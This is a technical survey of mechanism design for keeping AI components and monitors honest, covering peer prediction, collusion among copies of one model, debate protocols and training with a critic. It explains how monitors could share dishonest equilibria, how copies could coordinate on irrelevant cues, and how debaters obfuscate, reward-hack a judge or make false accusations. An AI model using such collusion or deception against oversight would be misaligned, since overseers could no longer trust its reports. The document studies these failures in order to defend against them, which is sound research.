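Groves transfers can even do harm in this setting. Suppose acting is worth 1 to each of five detectors if all five signals are 1, and −3 otherwise. The system calculates these values from the reports and adds the other four detectors' values to each one's reward. If four detectors saw 1 and report it, the fifth gains by reporting 1 even if it saw 0, because it loses 3 from the action but receives a transfer of 4. Without the transfers, it would report 0 to avoid the loss.

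### Interdependent values

Economists call values like the detectors' *interdependent*, because one participant's information affects what an outcome is worth to another. The planner and the map reader in the first section also have interdependent values. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) points out that the strongest guarantee still possible in such cases is ex post equilibrium, though even that often can't be achieved.

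*The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) gives a simple example in which two modules choose between a safe plan, worth 0 to both, and a risky one. Each module observes a number between −1 and 1. The risky plan is worth a module's own number plus half of the other's, so the modules usually prefer the same plan, but not always.

Suppose module 1 observed −0.2. If module 2 observed 0.2, the risky plan is worth −0.1 to module 1 and 0.1 to module 2. If module 2 observed 0.6, the plan is worth 0.1 to module 1 and 0.5 to module 2. Module 2 prefers the risky plan in both cases, so an honest rule has to choose the same plan in both. Otherwise module 2 would always report whichever number gets the risky plan. The rule therefore can't respond to the change in module 1's preference, even though module 2's observation justifies that change. Similar steps connect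 all the other combinations of preferences, so the only honest rules are those that ignore the reports.

Feng and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally when information is continuous and the rule uses neither transfers nor chance. A little interdependence combined with a little disagreement is enough. Even a dictatorship fails, because a dictator would sometimes want to change its report after learning what the others know. The theorem doesn't cover coarse information, as when a module knows only whether its number is positive.

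This needn't discourage engineers too much, because any gain from lying counts under the theorem, however small. Suppose the risky plan is worth, to each module, its own number plus 0.95 times the other's, and the system chooses the plan whenever the two reported numbers add up to more than 0. A module can then gain at most 0.05 by lying.

Transfers also help in this example. When the system chooses the risky plan, it can add half of the other module's number to each module's reward. If the numbers are 0.6 and −0.4, the plan is worth 0.4 to module 1 and −0.1 to module 2 before the transfers, and 0.2 to each afterwards. Both modules now gain from the risky plan exactly when the numbers add up to more than 0, and honesty is an ex post equilibrium again.

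This remedy fails for most problems in which each component holds several pieces of information. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, prove that, even with transfers, the only rules that honesty in ex post equilibrium can support are constant ones, which always choose the same outcome. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Each agent's information is continuous and has at least two dimensions.
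- Values are interdependent.
- The rule doesn't use chance.
- The valuations are *generic*, which excludes special cases that depend on an exact coincidence.

For example, suppose each component observes both how risky a plan is and how long it would take. Each component has some rate at which it would accept more risk to save time. Jehiel and colleagues show that a rule that isn't constant requires all the components to share some of these rates, and generic valuations don't satisfy this condition.

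Bikhchandani (2006) explains in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* that the theorem also needs at least two agents with a stake in every choice between two outcomes. A bidder that cares only about what it wins doesn't mind which rival gets the item, so the theorem doesn't necessarily apply to auctions. Bikhchandani constructs an auction in which honesty is an ex post equilibrium even though bidders have several pieces of information, but nobody gets the item when the two highest values are close.

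Modules that bid for control might fit this exception if each cares only about its own turn. Monitors that all care whether the system goes ahead with a plan don't fit it. An engineer can still give them exactly the same reward, which is one of the coincidences that the theorem excludes, but then one faulty monitor can make lying worthwhile for the others. (A weaker standard may also be enough. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007), in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, show by example that a rule can sometimes work if each agent's strategy only has to be best given what the mechanism reveals.)

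### Scoring one report against another

A system that can't check a report against the facts may still be able to check it against other reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed this in 2005 and called it *peer prediction*. What one observer sees is usually related to what another sees, so the system turns each report into a forecast of another participant's report and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

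Bergemann and colleagues work through an example with two agents, which could be two monitors inspecting a program. The program is equally likely to be safe or flawed. If it is safe, neither monitor sees a flaw. If it is flawed, exactly one monitor sees the flaw, and each is equally likely to be the one. A monitor should report H if it saw no flaw and L if it saw one. The engineer wants to run the program only if neither monitor saw a flaw, but each monitor always prefers to run it.

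Rewarding agreement wouldn't work, because a monitor that found the flaw knows the other monitor missed it and would report H to agree.

Peer prediction uses the monitors' beliefs about each other instead. A monitor that saw no flaw believes with probability 2/3 that the other also saw none. A monitor that found the flaw is certain that the other saw none. The system treats a report of H as the first forecast and a report of L as the second, and gives each a quadratic score. The score is twice the probability the forecast gave to the other monitor's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities.

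| Report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other monitor is honest, a monitor scores 2/9 more on average by reporting honestly, whether or not it found the flaw. A monitor that saw no flaw averages 5/9 by reporting H and 1/3 by reporting L. One that found the flaw gets 1 by reporting L and 7/9 by reporting H. The system also subtracts whatever the monitor gains from running the program, so only the score affects the monitor's choice.

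But the same scores support a dishonest equilibrium, in which one monitor always reports H and the other always reports L, regardless of their observations. If the other monitor always reports L, reporting H scores 1/9 and reporting L scores −1, so H is best. If the other always reports H, reporting L scores 1 and reporting H scores 7/9, so L is best. Neither monitor can raise its score by changing its report alone, and the system never runs the program.

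The monitor that always reports L does better under this arrangement than if both were honest, because it gets 1 every time instead of averaging 2/3. Monitors could also skip the inspection altogether. If each reports H at random with probability 5/6, neither can do better by changing its own strategy, and each again averages 2/3.

### Bets large enough to outweigh any motive

Bergemann and colleagues prove a much more general result. If each agent's possible types all have different beliefs about the other agents' types, rewards of this kind can support any behaviour the agents are capable of, regardless of their preferences. The system multiplies the score by a number large enough to outweigh any gain from lying, and sets an unlimited penalty for disobedience.

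Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean applied the same logic to auctions in the 1980s. A bidder's value for an item often affects what it expects other bidders to report, so the seller can attach a different bet on those reports to each bid. A bidder expects to break even on its bet if it bids honestly and to lose if it doesn't. Because the seller can make the bets as large as necessary, bidders can end up with no profit from their private information.

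This approach needs very large rewards when types have similar beliefs. Suppose a monitor of one type assigns probability 0.60 to the other monitor reporting H, and a monitor of another type assigns 0.61. Imitating the other type lowers the expected score by only 0.0002. To cancel a gain of 1 from lying, the system has to multiply the scores by 5,000. A single reward then varies by about 2,000 depending on what the other monitor reports, so a learning algorithm might need around a million reports to detect a difference of 1.

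Economists object to such bets because real bidders are poor or cautious. Bergemann and colleagues note that rewards for AI agents can be free and unbounded, which is true of the numbers used as rewards in a training run. But noise still slows learning, and code that limits the size of rewards would remove the incentive to report honestly.

The designer in this model also has to know exactly what each type believes about the others, and training keeps changing what components believe. The requirement that types hold different beliefs causes another problem when the designer wants to learn about aims. If a well-meaning component and a hostile one have the same beliefs about their peers, every report gives both the same expected score, so the designer cannot use bets on the peers' reports to tell them apart.

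### Two components with opposite biases

Another scheme by Bergemann and colleagues avoids the problem of several equilibria, but it works only if the agents disagree in a particular way. Two agents observe a quantity and each choose a number. The engineer wants both numbers to equal the quantity, but never sees it. Each agent's loss is the squared distance between its number and its ideal, which is the quantity plus a bias. The engineer knows only how the two biases are related, not what they are.

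In the simplest case, where the biases are equal and opposite, the general formula reduces to a penalty on disagreement. If the biases are 0.2 and −0.2, and each agent's penalty is 4.5 times the square of the difference between their numbers, the only equilibrium has one agent reporting 0.02 too high and the other 0.02 too low. Without the penalty, each would be off by 0.2. Increasing the penalty can bring their numbers as close to the truth as the engineer wants.

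If both biases were 0.2, the agents would choose the same wrong number and incur no penalty. Copies of one model are likely to share biases, so they would be poor candidates for this scheme.

### Doing without the designer's knowledge

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) works without knowing the participants' beliefs. Each participant gives an answer and forecasts how common each answer will be. The method then rewards answers that are more common than the participants forecast. If 30% of monitors report a security hole and the average forecast was 20%, reporting the hole earns a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an honest participant expects its answer to beat the forecast. The original version needs an unlimited number of participants, though later ones work with few.

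*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) has the system learn the beliefs instead. The system estimates how the agents' observations are correlated and sets rewards that keep honesty the best strategy even if the estimate is somewhat wrong. As the estimate improves, the system lowers the payments. The paper proves that reports stay truthful with high probability, but it assumes that agents care only about the current round's reward and that the pattern of their observations never changes. A component that trains on long-term reward might distort the early estimates to earn more later.

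A third approach gives participants many similar questions, so that the pattern can be found in the reports themselves. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) presents such a mechanism, which comes closest to making honesty a dominant strategy. For questions with C possible answers, it needs at least two participants and 2C questions, so four yes-or-no questions are enough.

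Suppose monitors A and B answer eight questions. The system splits the questions into two groups and counts how often each pair of answers occurs in each group.

| Questions | Both yes | A yes, B no | A no, B yes | Both no | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2×1 − 1×0 = 2 |
| Last four | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1×2 − 0×1 = 2 |

Each monitor's payment is the product of the two determinants, which is 4 here. If A had answered yes to everything, both determinants would have been 0, so A would have earned nothing.

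A monitor that distorts its answers multiplies the expected determinant of each group by a factor between −1 and 1. If A flips each answer with probability 0.1, the factor is 0.8. The expected payment contains this factor twice, so it falls to 64% of what honesty would earn. B's own distortions also multiply the payment, but they don't affect A's factor. Honesty is therefore best for A whatever B's factor is. (If B's answers carry no information, A's expected payment is 0 whatever it does.)

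Kong calls a mechanism *dominantly truthful* if it meets two requirements. Honesty must give the highest expected payment whatever strategies the others use. It must also give a strictly higher expected payment than any strategy except a relabelling, as long as at least one participant with related information is honest. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) explains that the second requirement rules out a flat fee, which pays the same for lying as for honesty.

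A component that relabels its answers swaps them consistently, for example by saying yes for no and no for yes. This makes both determinants negative and leaves their product unchanged, so the component earns exactly the same reward as it would for honest answers. Han and colleagues note that no peer prediction mechanism can prevent this unless the designer has some prior knowledge. An engineer could detect a swap with a few questions whose answers are known.

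"Whatever strategies the others use" also covers less than it seems to. Kong assumes that the questions look alike in advance, that participants care only about the payment and don't communicate, and that each one applies the same strategy to every question, using only its own private answer. The theorem doesn't cover a monitor whose objective favors plan B, or one that changes its strategy from one question to the next.

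Copies of a language model could violate these assumptions without communicating. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be right, and two monitors each answer correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Suppose also that half the files have names with an even number of letters. If both monitors instead answered yes for those files and no for the rest, they would always agree, and their expected payment would be almost eight times as high. Kong's theorem excludes this by assuming that a strategy can't depend on the file's name, but two copies of one model might well learn to rely on the same irrelevant cue in training.

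Kong's theorem also assumes that participants already have their answers and need no effort to find them. No mechanism of this kind can make effort worthwhile regardless of what the others do, because a careful report earns nothing if nobody else has made an effort. Within these limits, needing only a small number of questions is an advance over earlier dominantly truthful schemes, which rewarded other measures of how much one report reveals about another, such as Shannon's mutual information. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that no fixed number of questions gives an exactly unbiased estimate of Shannon's measure.

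### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models that write long answers. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target answer before and after reading the source answer. The source model's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. The score is 0.92 if the source answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, and −0.69 if it lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1.

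The expert supplies the beliefs that link one answer to another, a job that Bergemann and colleagues give to the designer. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if all the models have the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. This is weaker than dominance. When prior beliefs differ, a second theorem shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. With four possible answers and fairly mild disagreement, the formula can require about 720 participants and 720 experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so it relied on the method working better than the theorem guarantees.

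In that experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score, without using the correct answers.

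This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a language model judge the answers directly, even one with 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive for such a weak expert, but three of the four participants were honest, so most of the answers the expert had to predict were honest. The pairs were also fixed in advance, so the model could not search for answers that would fool the expert.

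In further tests, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model and varied the size of the expert. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction generally worked better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. They suggest this is because a weak expert has to rely on the source, while a strong one can work out the target answer by itself, so a misleading source harms the weak expert's prediction more. They saw the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

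The advantage reverses when the expert is large. The table shows how closely each method's scores tracked whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for a direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

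All of these correlations are low, partly because a score can vary continuously while an answer is only right or wrong. But with the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones. The results also depend on the choice of expert in ways that size doesn't explain. When the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion one and 74% with a 7-billion one. An engineer would have to test each expert on questions with known answers before trusting it on the rest.

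The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores within each subject area, it was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction did worst in some of the areas where automatic checks are hardest to find. It also can't correct a mistake that all the models share, because an answer containing that mistake helps to predict the other models' answers.

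When a strong expert, Mistral-7B, scored four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group or more. With an expert of only 360 million parameters, honest copies still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were.

Qiu and colleagues also used this smaller expert to test what happens when one copy switches from honesty to deception while the others keep their answers. On the whole, honesty scored better whether one, two or three of the four copies were deceptive. This is the closest their experiments come to a test of dominance, but the only alternative to honesty was a fixed instruction to deceive. A model trained to maximize the expert's score might find lies that score higher than these did.

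## Dishonest equilibria, collusion and debate

Honest reporting was an equilibrium in the peer prediction example, but so was one monitor always reporting a flaw and the other never reporting one. Dishonest equilibria can remain even when honesty is a dominant strategy. When two modules in a second-price auction bid 100 and 0, neither gains by switching to an honest bid, so training may not change their bids. *Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) cites experiments with second-price auctions and Clarke's mechanism in which very few human participants revealed their true values, even though honesty was a dominant strategy.

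A mechanism *partially implements* a goal if at least one equilibrium gives the desired outcome, and *fully implements* it if every equilibrium does. The revelation principle guarantees only partial implementation, so an engineer who can't control which equilibrium the components reach needs a stronger guarantee.

### Maskin's theorem

Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, worked out which goals a mechanism can fully implement in Nash equilibrium. (The paper had circulated since 1977.) A goal here is a rule that lists one or more acceptable outcomes for each combination of preferences. Two conditions matter:

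- *Monotonicity*: suppose plan X is acceptable, and then preferences change, but every plan that was no better than X for a component is still no better for it. Then X must still be acceptable.
- *No veto power*: a plan must be acceptable if every component, or every component but one, ranks it first.

Majority vote between two plans meets both conditions when five modules vote. A plan with a majority keeps that majority if no module switches to the other plan, and a plan that four modules rank first has a majority.

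Plurality voting isn't monotonic. Suppose again that two modules rank A first, two rank B first, and the fifth ranks C first, B second and A last, so that A wins on the alphabetical tie-break. Now suppose the fifth module comes to prefer B to C. A is still its last choice, so A hasn't fallen in any module's ranking, but B now wins by three votes to two.

Monotonicity is necessary for full implementation. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that produces A in the first case. Then no module can get an outcome it prefers to A by changing only its own message. This is still true in the second case, because no module has come to prefer another outcome to A. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium and produce A, although the plurality winner is now B, so no mechanism can fully implement the plurality rule.

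With three or more components, monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) proves this with a mechanism in which each component announces a plan, everyone's preferences, and a whole number.

- If all the components announce the same preferences and the same plan, and the plan is acceptable under those preferences, the system chooses it.
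- If exactly one component disagrees, it gets the plan it names only if that plan would be no better for it under the preferences that the others announced. Otherwise the agreed plan stands.
- In every other case, the numbers determine whose plan wins, in such a way that any component could have won by announcing a different number.

If everyone is truthful, a component that disagrees can only get plans it likes no better. If everyone agrees on a lie that leads to an unacceptable plan X, monotonicity implies that some component truly prefers another plan Y to X, although under the announced preferences it does not. That component can object, name Y and get it. Any other disagreement is an equilibrium only if all the components, or all but one, already have their favourite plan, and the no-veto-power condition makes that plan acceptable.

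The no-veto-power condition isn't strictly necessary for full implementation. Maskin and Sjostrom discuss a rule that accepts exactly those plans that every participant likes at least as much as a fixed default. A mechanism can fully implement this rule even though the rule lets each participant block any plan, as an engineer might want for safety monitors.

These results are hard to use inside an AI system, because they assume that every component knows every other component's preferences. Maskin and Sjostrom describe extensions to private information, but these need Bayesian incentive compatibility and a more complicated form of monotonicity. Even if a good equilibrium exists, training might not reach it. Maskin and Sjostrom cite one result in which participants who keep adjusting their strategies generally don't settle at the equilibrium, and another in which an evolutionary process leads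 to the wrong equilibrium.

Accepting Nash equilibrium in place of dominance doesn't avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem either. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1977 that if a rule must pick exactly one plan for every combination of strict rankings, and at least three plans can win, then only a dictatorship is monotonic. A rule can avoid this result by accepting several plans at once, such as every plan unless some other plan is better for all the components. But that rule may exclude very few plans. For the delivery robot with a speed module and a battery module, it would accept all three routes.

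### Dominant honesty with no bad equilibria

Saijo and colleagues combine the two standards in *secure implementation*, which requires that a mechanism's dominant strategies and all its Nash equilibria produce the wanted outcome. Components then produce that outcome whichever equilibrium they learn to play.

The median rule fails this test. Suppose again that five modules have ideal search times of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 minutes, but all of them report 0. The median is 0, and no module can change it alone, because the other four reports would still be 0. These reports form a Nash equilibrium, even though most modules would prefer the honest result of 5.

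Saijo and colleagues prove that secure implementation is possible exactly when the rule is strategy-proof and has the *rectangular property*. A rule has this property if false reports lead to the same outcome as honest ones whenever each component would get the same payoff by switching to the truth while the others kept lying. The median rule in the example lacks this property because every module is indifferent between its lie and the truth, but the outcome is 0 instead of 5.

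When components choose between two options and their values can be any numbers, no mechanism securely implements the choice with the highest total value, even with unlimited transfers. Requiring unanimous approval works in a limited sense, because any component can block a plan it dislikes. But if two components mistakenly vote against a plan that everybody wants, neither can get it approved by changing only its own vote, so the rule works only if rejection always counts as an acceptable outcome.

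Dishonest equilibria are much easier to rule out when decisions are graded. Suppose each of the five modules loses the square of the distance between the chosen search time and its ideal. The total loss is smallest at the average of their ideals, 5.4 minutes. Under a Groves mechanism, the module whose ideal is 8 could still get exactly 8 by reporting 21, but this would reduce its loss by only 6.76 and its transfer by 40.56, because the other modules would lose that much more. Any false report moves the average and leaves the module worse off, whatever the others report, so honest reporting is the only equilibrium. An engineer may therefore get a much stronger guarantee by asking how long to search instead of whether to search.

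Saijo and colleagues prove that secure implementation also produces the right outcome in every equilibrium where components act on a shared signal, provided that no component gains by ignoring the signal on its own.

### Lies that work only in groups

All these guarantees apply when one component changes its report and the others don't. A group may be able to gain even when none of its members could gain alone. In the earlier example of Clarke's charges, plan A is worth 5 to module 1, while plan B is worth 3 to module 2 and 1 to module 3. The table shows what happens if modules 2 and 3 exaggerate.

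| Module 2's claim for B | Module 3's claim for B | Plan | Module 2's gain after charges | Module 3's gain after charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 1 (honest) | A | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 (honest) | B | −1 | 1 |
| 3 (honest) | 6 | B | 3 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | B | 3 | 1 |

A module that exaggerates alone pays more than B is worth to it. If both claim 6, neither pays anything, because the system would still pick B if either one were removed. The total value falls from 5 to 4 because B replaces module 1's plan. Neither module gains by reporting truthfully while the other is still lying.

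A rule is *group strategy-proof* if no group can misreport together in a way that benefits every member. The median rule qualifies because raising the median above 5 minutes would require at least one module with an ideal of 5 or less to report a higher number, and that module would be worse off with a longer search. This protects the honest equilibrium against collusion, but it doesn't prevent modules from starting in a bad equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom note that majority vote between two options is also group strategy-proof when the number of voters is odd.

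A group of components has more ways to manipulate a mechanism if its members can pay one another. No Groves mechanism for choosing between two plans can withstand every such group. If components' values can vary widely enough, a rule that never gives one component a reason to bribe another must always choose the same outcome. Letting components trade reward or compute may therefore weaken a mechanism that would otherwise work.

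People don't always collude when they can. Feri, Gantner and colleagues tested Clarke's mechanism in a laboratory and found little evidence of collusion without communication, even though participants knew everyone's preferences and had a simple joint lie available. This is only mildly reassuring about AI components, because they may repeat the same decision thousands of times and may be copies of one network.

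### Copies that choose alike

Suppose module 1 values plan A at 5, and two copies of one network each value plan B at 2. If they are all honest, A wins and the copies get nothing. If only one copy claims 6, B wins, but that copy pays 3 for a plan worth 2 to it. If both copies claim 6, B wins again, and each gets 2 and pays nothing.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, but if the copies always report the same number, neither will ever lie alone. Either both are honest and get 0 each, or both claim 6 and get 2 each.

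Decision theorists disagree about how such a copy should reason. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by its effects. One copy's report doesn't cause the other's, so this theory supports the usual definition of dominance. Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by the outcomes one should expect given that it was made. A copy that claims 6 should expect the other to claim 6 too, so by this standard lying is better.

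For components that learn from reward, the training method may matter more than this dispute. If training makes a report more or less likely based only on the reward of the copy that made it, the liar loses 1 from an isolated exaggeration, so training discourages it, even if both copies share the same weights. If training instead adds the copies' rewards together, the honest copy's gain of 2 outweighs the liar's loss of 1, so training encourages the exaggeration. Selecting whole networks by their total reward has the same effect, because a network whose copies both claim 6 earns 4 and an honest network earns nothing. The same mechanism and network can therefore produce honest or false reports, depending on how training assigns credit.

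### Whether designers can make collusion hard

Eric Drexler, who has long advocated building advanced AI as a collection of separate services, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion is fragile among systems that differ in their knowledge, abilities and tasks, especially if they have few chances to communicate and little shared history. Developers can also assign some of them to find faults in the others' work. A conspiracy may need every member to keep quiet because one honest report can expose it.

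Suppose ten monitors could all gain by hiding a flaw, but each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The probability that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the ten are copies that always decide alike, the probability is 80%, and adding more copies doesn't reduce it.

The main objection is that this independence may be hard to get. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, and if all the monitors make the same mistake, a flaw stays hidden just as it would if they had agreed to hide it. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, includes an open problem on what "independent" would have to mean for safety methods that rely on several models. It also points out that AI systems may be better than people at making credible commitments, since one system might be able to show another some of its code or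 reasoning. They might also coordinate in ways that people wouldn't expect and so would find hard to detect.

Rewarding components for exposing one another also requires a judge that can tell true accusations from false ones. If the judge often accepts false accusations, a component can earn the reward without finding any flaw.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI system gives an answer, another disputes it, and a human judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so the debaters can't both raise their rewards by colluding. A debater could still collude if it cared about something other than the reward.

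*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a code review. The first debater submits a large change to a program, and the second claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step that depends on a software library. The judge then only has to check which version of the library the program uses.

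The original theory proved that such debates let a limited judge settle much harder problems than it could solve alone. But it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) recounts. When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can split a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the false part. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that no range contains one. Its opponent knows that one of these assertions is false, but has to factor the number to find out which.

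*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a debate method that lets an honest debater win with little more computation than solving the problem takes. The method needs only a fixed number of human judgements, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it.

The prover–estimator protocol is designed to avoid both problems. The *prover* states an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims. The *estimator* only has to assign probabilities to the subclaims, not find the false one, and the prover has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

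Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9. The prover splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true for the claim to be true, and the estimator's new probabilities imply that both are true with probability 0.7. The prover gains in proportion to the difference of 0.2 if it had said that 0.9 was too high, and loses the same amount if it had said that 0.9 was too low. The prover then picks one subclaim and the process repeats. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement. The stakes rise in each round so that an honest prover can recover at the end whatever it lost earlier.

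This removes the incentive to obfuscate. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the protocol:

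- An honest prover can guarantee itself an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on almost all questions, however powerful the estimator is. Here d is the number of levels in the argument, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most its probability of being right times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. The estimator's computation is larger than the prover's by a factor that depends on the size of this error and the shape of the argument.

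The first result assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition of stability.) If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject it, but the estimator can still defeat false answers because the second result needs neither assumption.

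Neither result makes honesty a dominant strategy, because the prover might get a higher reward for a false argument than for a true one if the estimator is poorly trained. The guarantee is for a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then plays its best response. In every such equilibrium, the prover's answer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided the assumptions hold on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions.

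This requirement is severe. Suppose ρ is 4, the argument has three levels, and the engineer wants the prover to be right 95% of the time. The assumptions can then fail on at most about 4 questions in 100,000. In this case, the theorem's bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of about 650 million and another that grows from 4,096 with four subclaims per level to about a billion with ten. These are worst-case bounds, and a trained estimator might need far less computation. But stable arguments often rely on many overlapping pieces of evidence, and the bound on computation is very large for such arguments.

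*How to Avoid Debate* studies protocols with only one prover, which would remove the risk that two debaters collude.

### Training with a critic

Debate has now had a substantial test in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the fraction of favourable votes. In the debate version, a critic also wrote a short comment for the judge to read, and was rewarded with the fraction of votes against the solution. The same network wrote both the solutions and the critic's comments, with different instructions for each role.

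| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Its larger benefit was preventing a decline in accuracy later in training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial. With the critic, the judge's verdicts and the model's answers stayed about as accurate as before. This matters when nobody knows the true answers, because an engineer then can't tell when to stop training.

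Debate improved the solutions without making the critic honest. In some runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved like critics instructed to argue against every solution. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic made false accusations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first debater reply to the critic made the weakened judge more accurate, which partly compensated for its weakness.

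Training with this reward also overcame instructions to give wrong answers. The first debater's accuracy began much lower under those instructions but eventually reached about the same peak as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is probably easier to train away than an aim the model has learned.

The benefits depended on keeping the two sides in balance. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Versions that allowed draws or used a critic that didn't learn did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the designer restricts them. They also describe work by Wells and co-authors, who used a similar setup and found that accuracy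 rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

A critic that doesn't train with the solver can still help in some cases. Kenton and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All of these results come from mathematics and may be too optimistic for questions of value or judgement, where persuasive but wrong arguments are harder to refute.

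### Rewards that depend on another component

In debate, the judge's mistakes limit what the rewards can achieve. Bergemann and colleagues design rewards that need no judge of the truth, but the designer has to know a good deal about the components' biases. Their scheme for two components with opposite biases penalizes disagreement, which brings both close to the truth. It also works when the biases differ in size, as long as the designer knows how to calculate one component's bias from the other's and a higher bias in one always comes with a lower bias in the other.

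Suppose the second component's bias is always −2 times the first's. The designer penalises both for disagreement, but penalises the second more heavily. If the biases are 0.1 and −0.2, the components disagree slightly in equilibrium, and the size of the disagreement reveals both biases. The rewards then correct each component by the right amount. In general, each one's error is

(η/2) × the difference between the biases,

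where η is a number the designer can make as small as it likes. With η at 0.1, one component is 0.015 too high and the other 0.015 too low. This is the only Nash equilibrium, so the components can't settle on a shared lie.

The result depends heavily on the curve. If the designer uses the same rewards but the biases are actually 0.1 and −0.1, the components' numbers are 0.043 and 0.023 too high. Stronger penalties bring the two numbers closer together, but both stay about 0.033 too high. An engineer who can't see the truth would mistake this close agreement for success.

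### A biased monitor with one best choice

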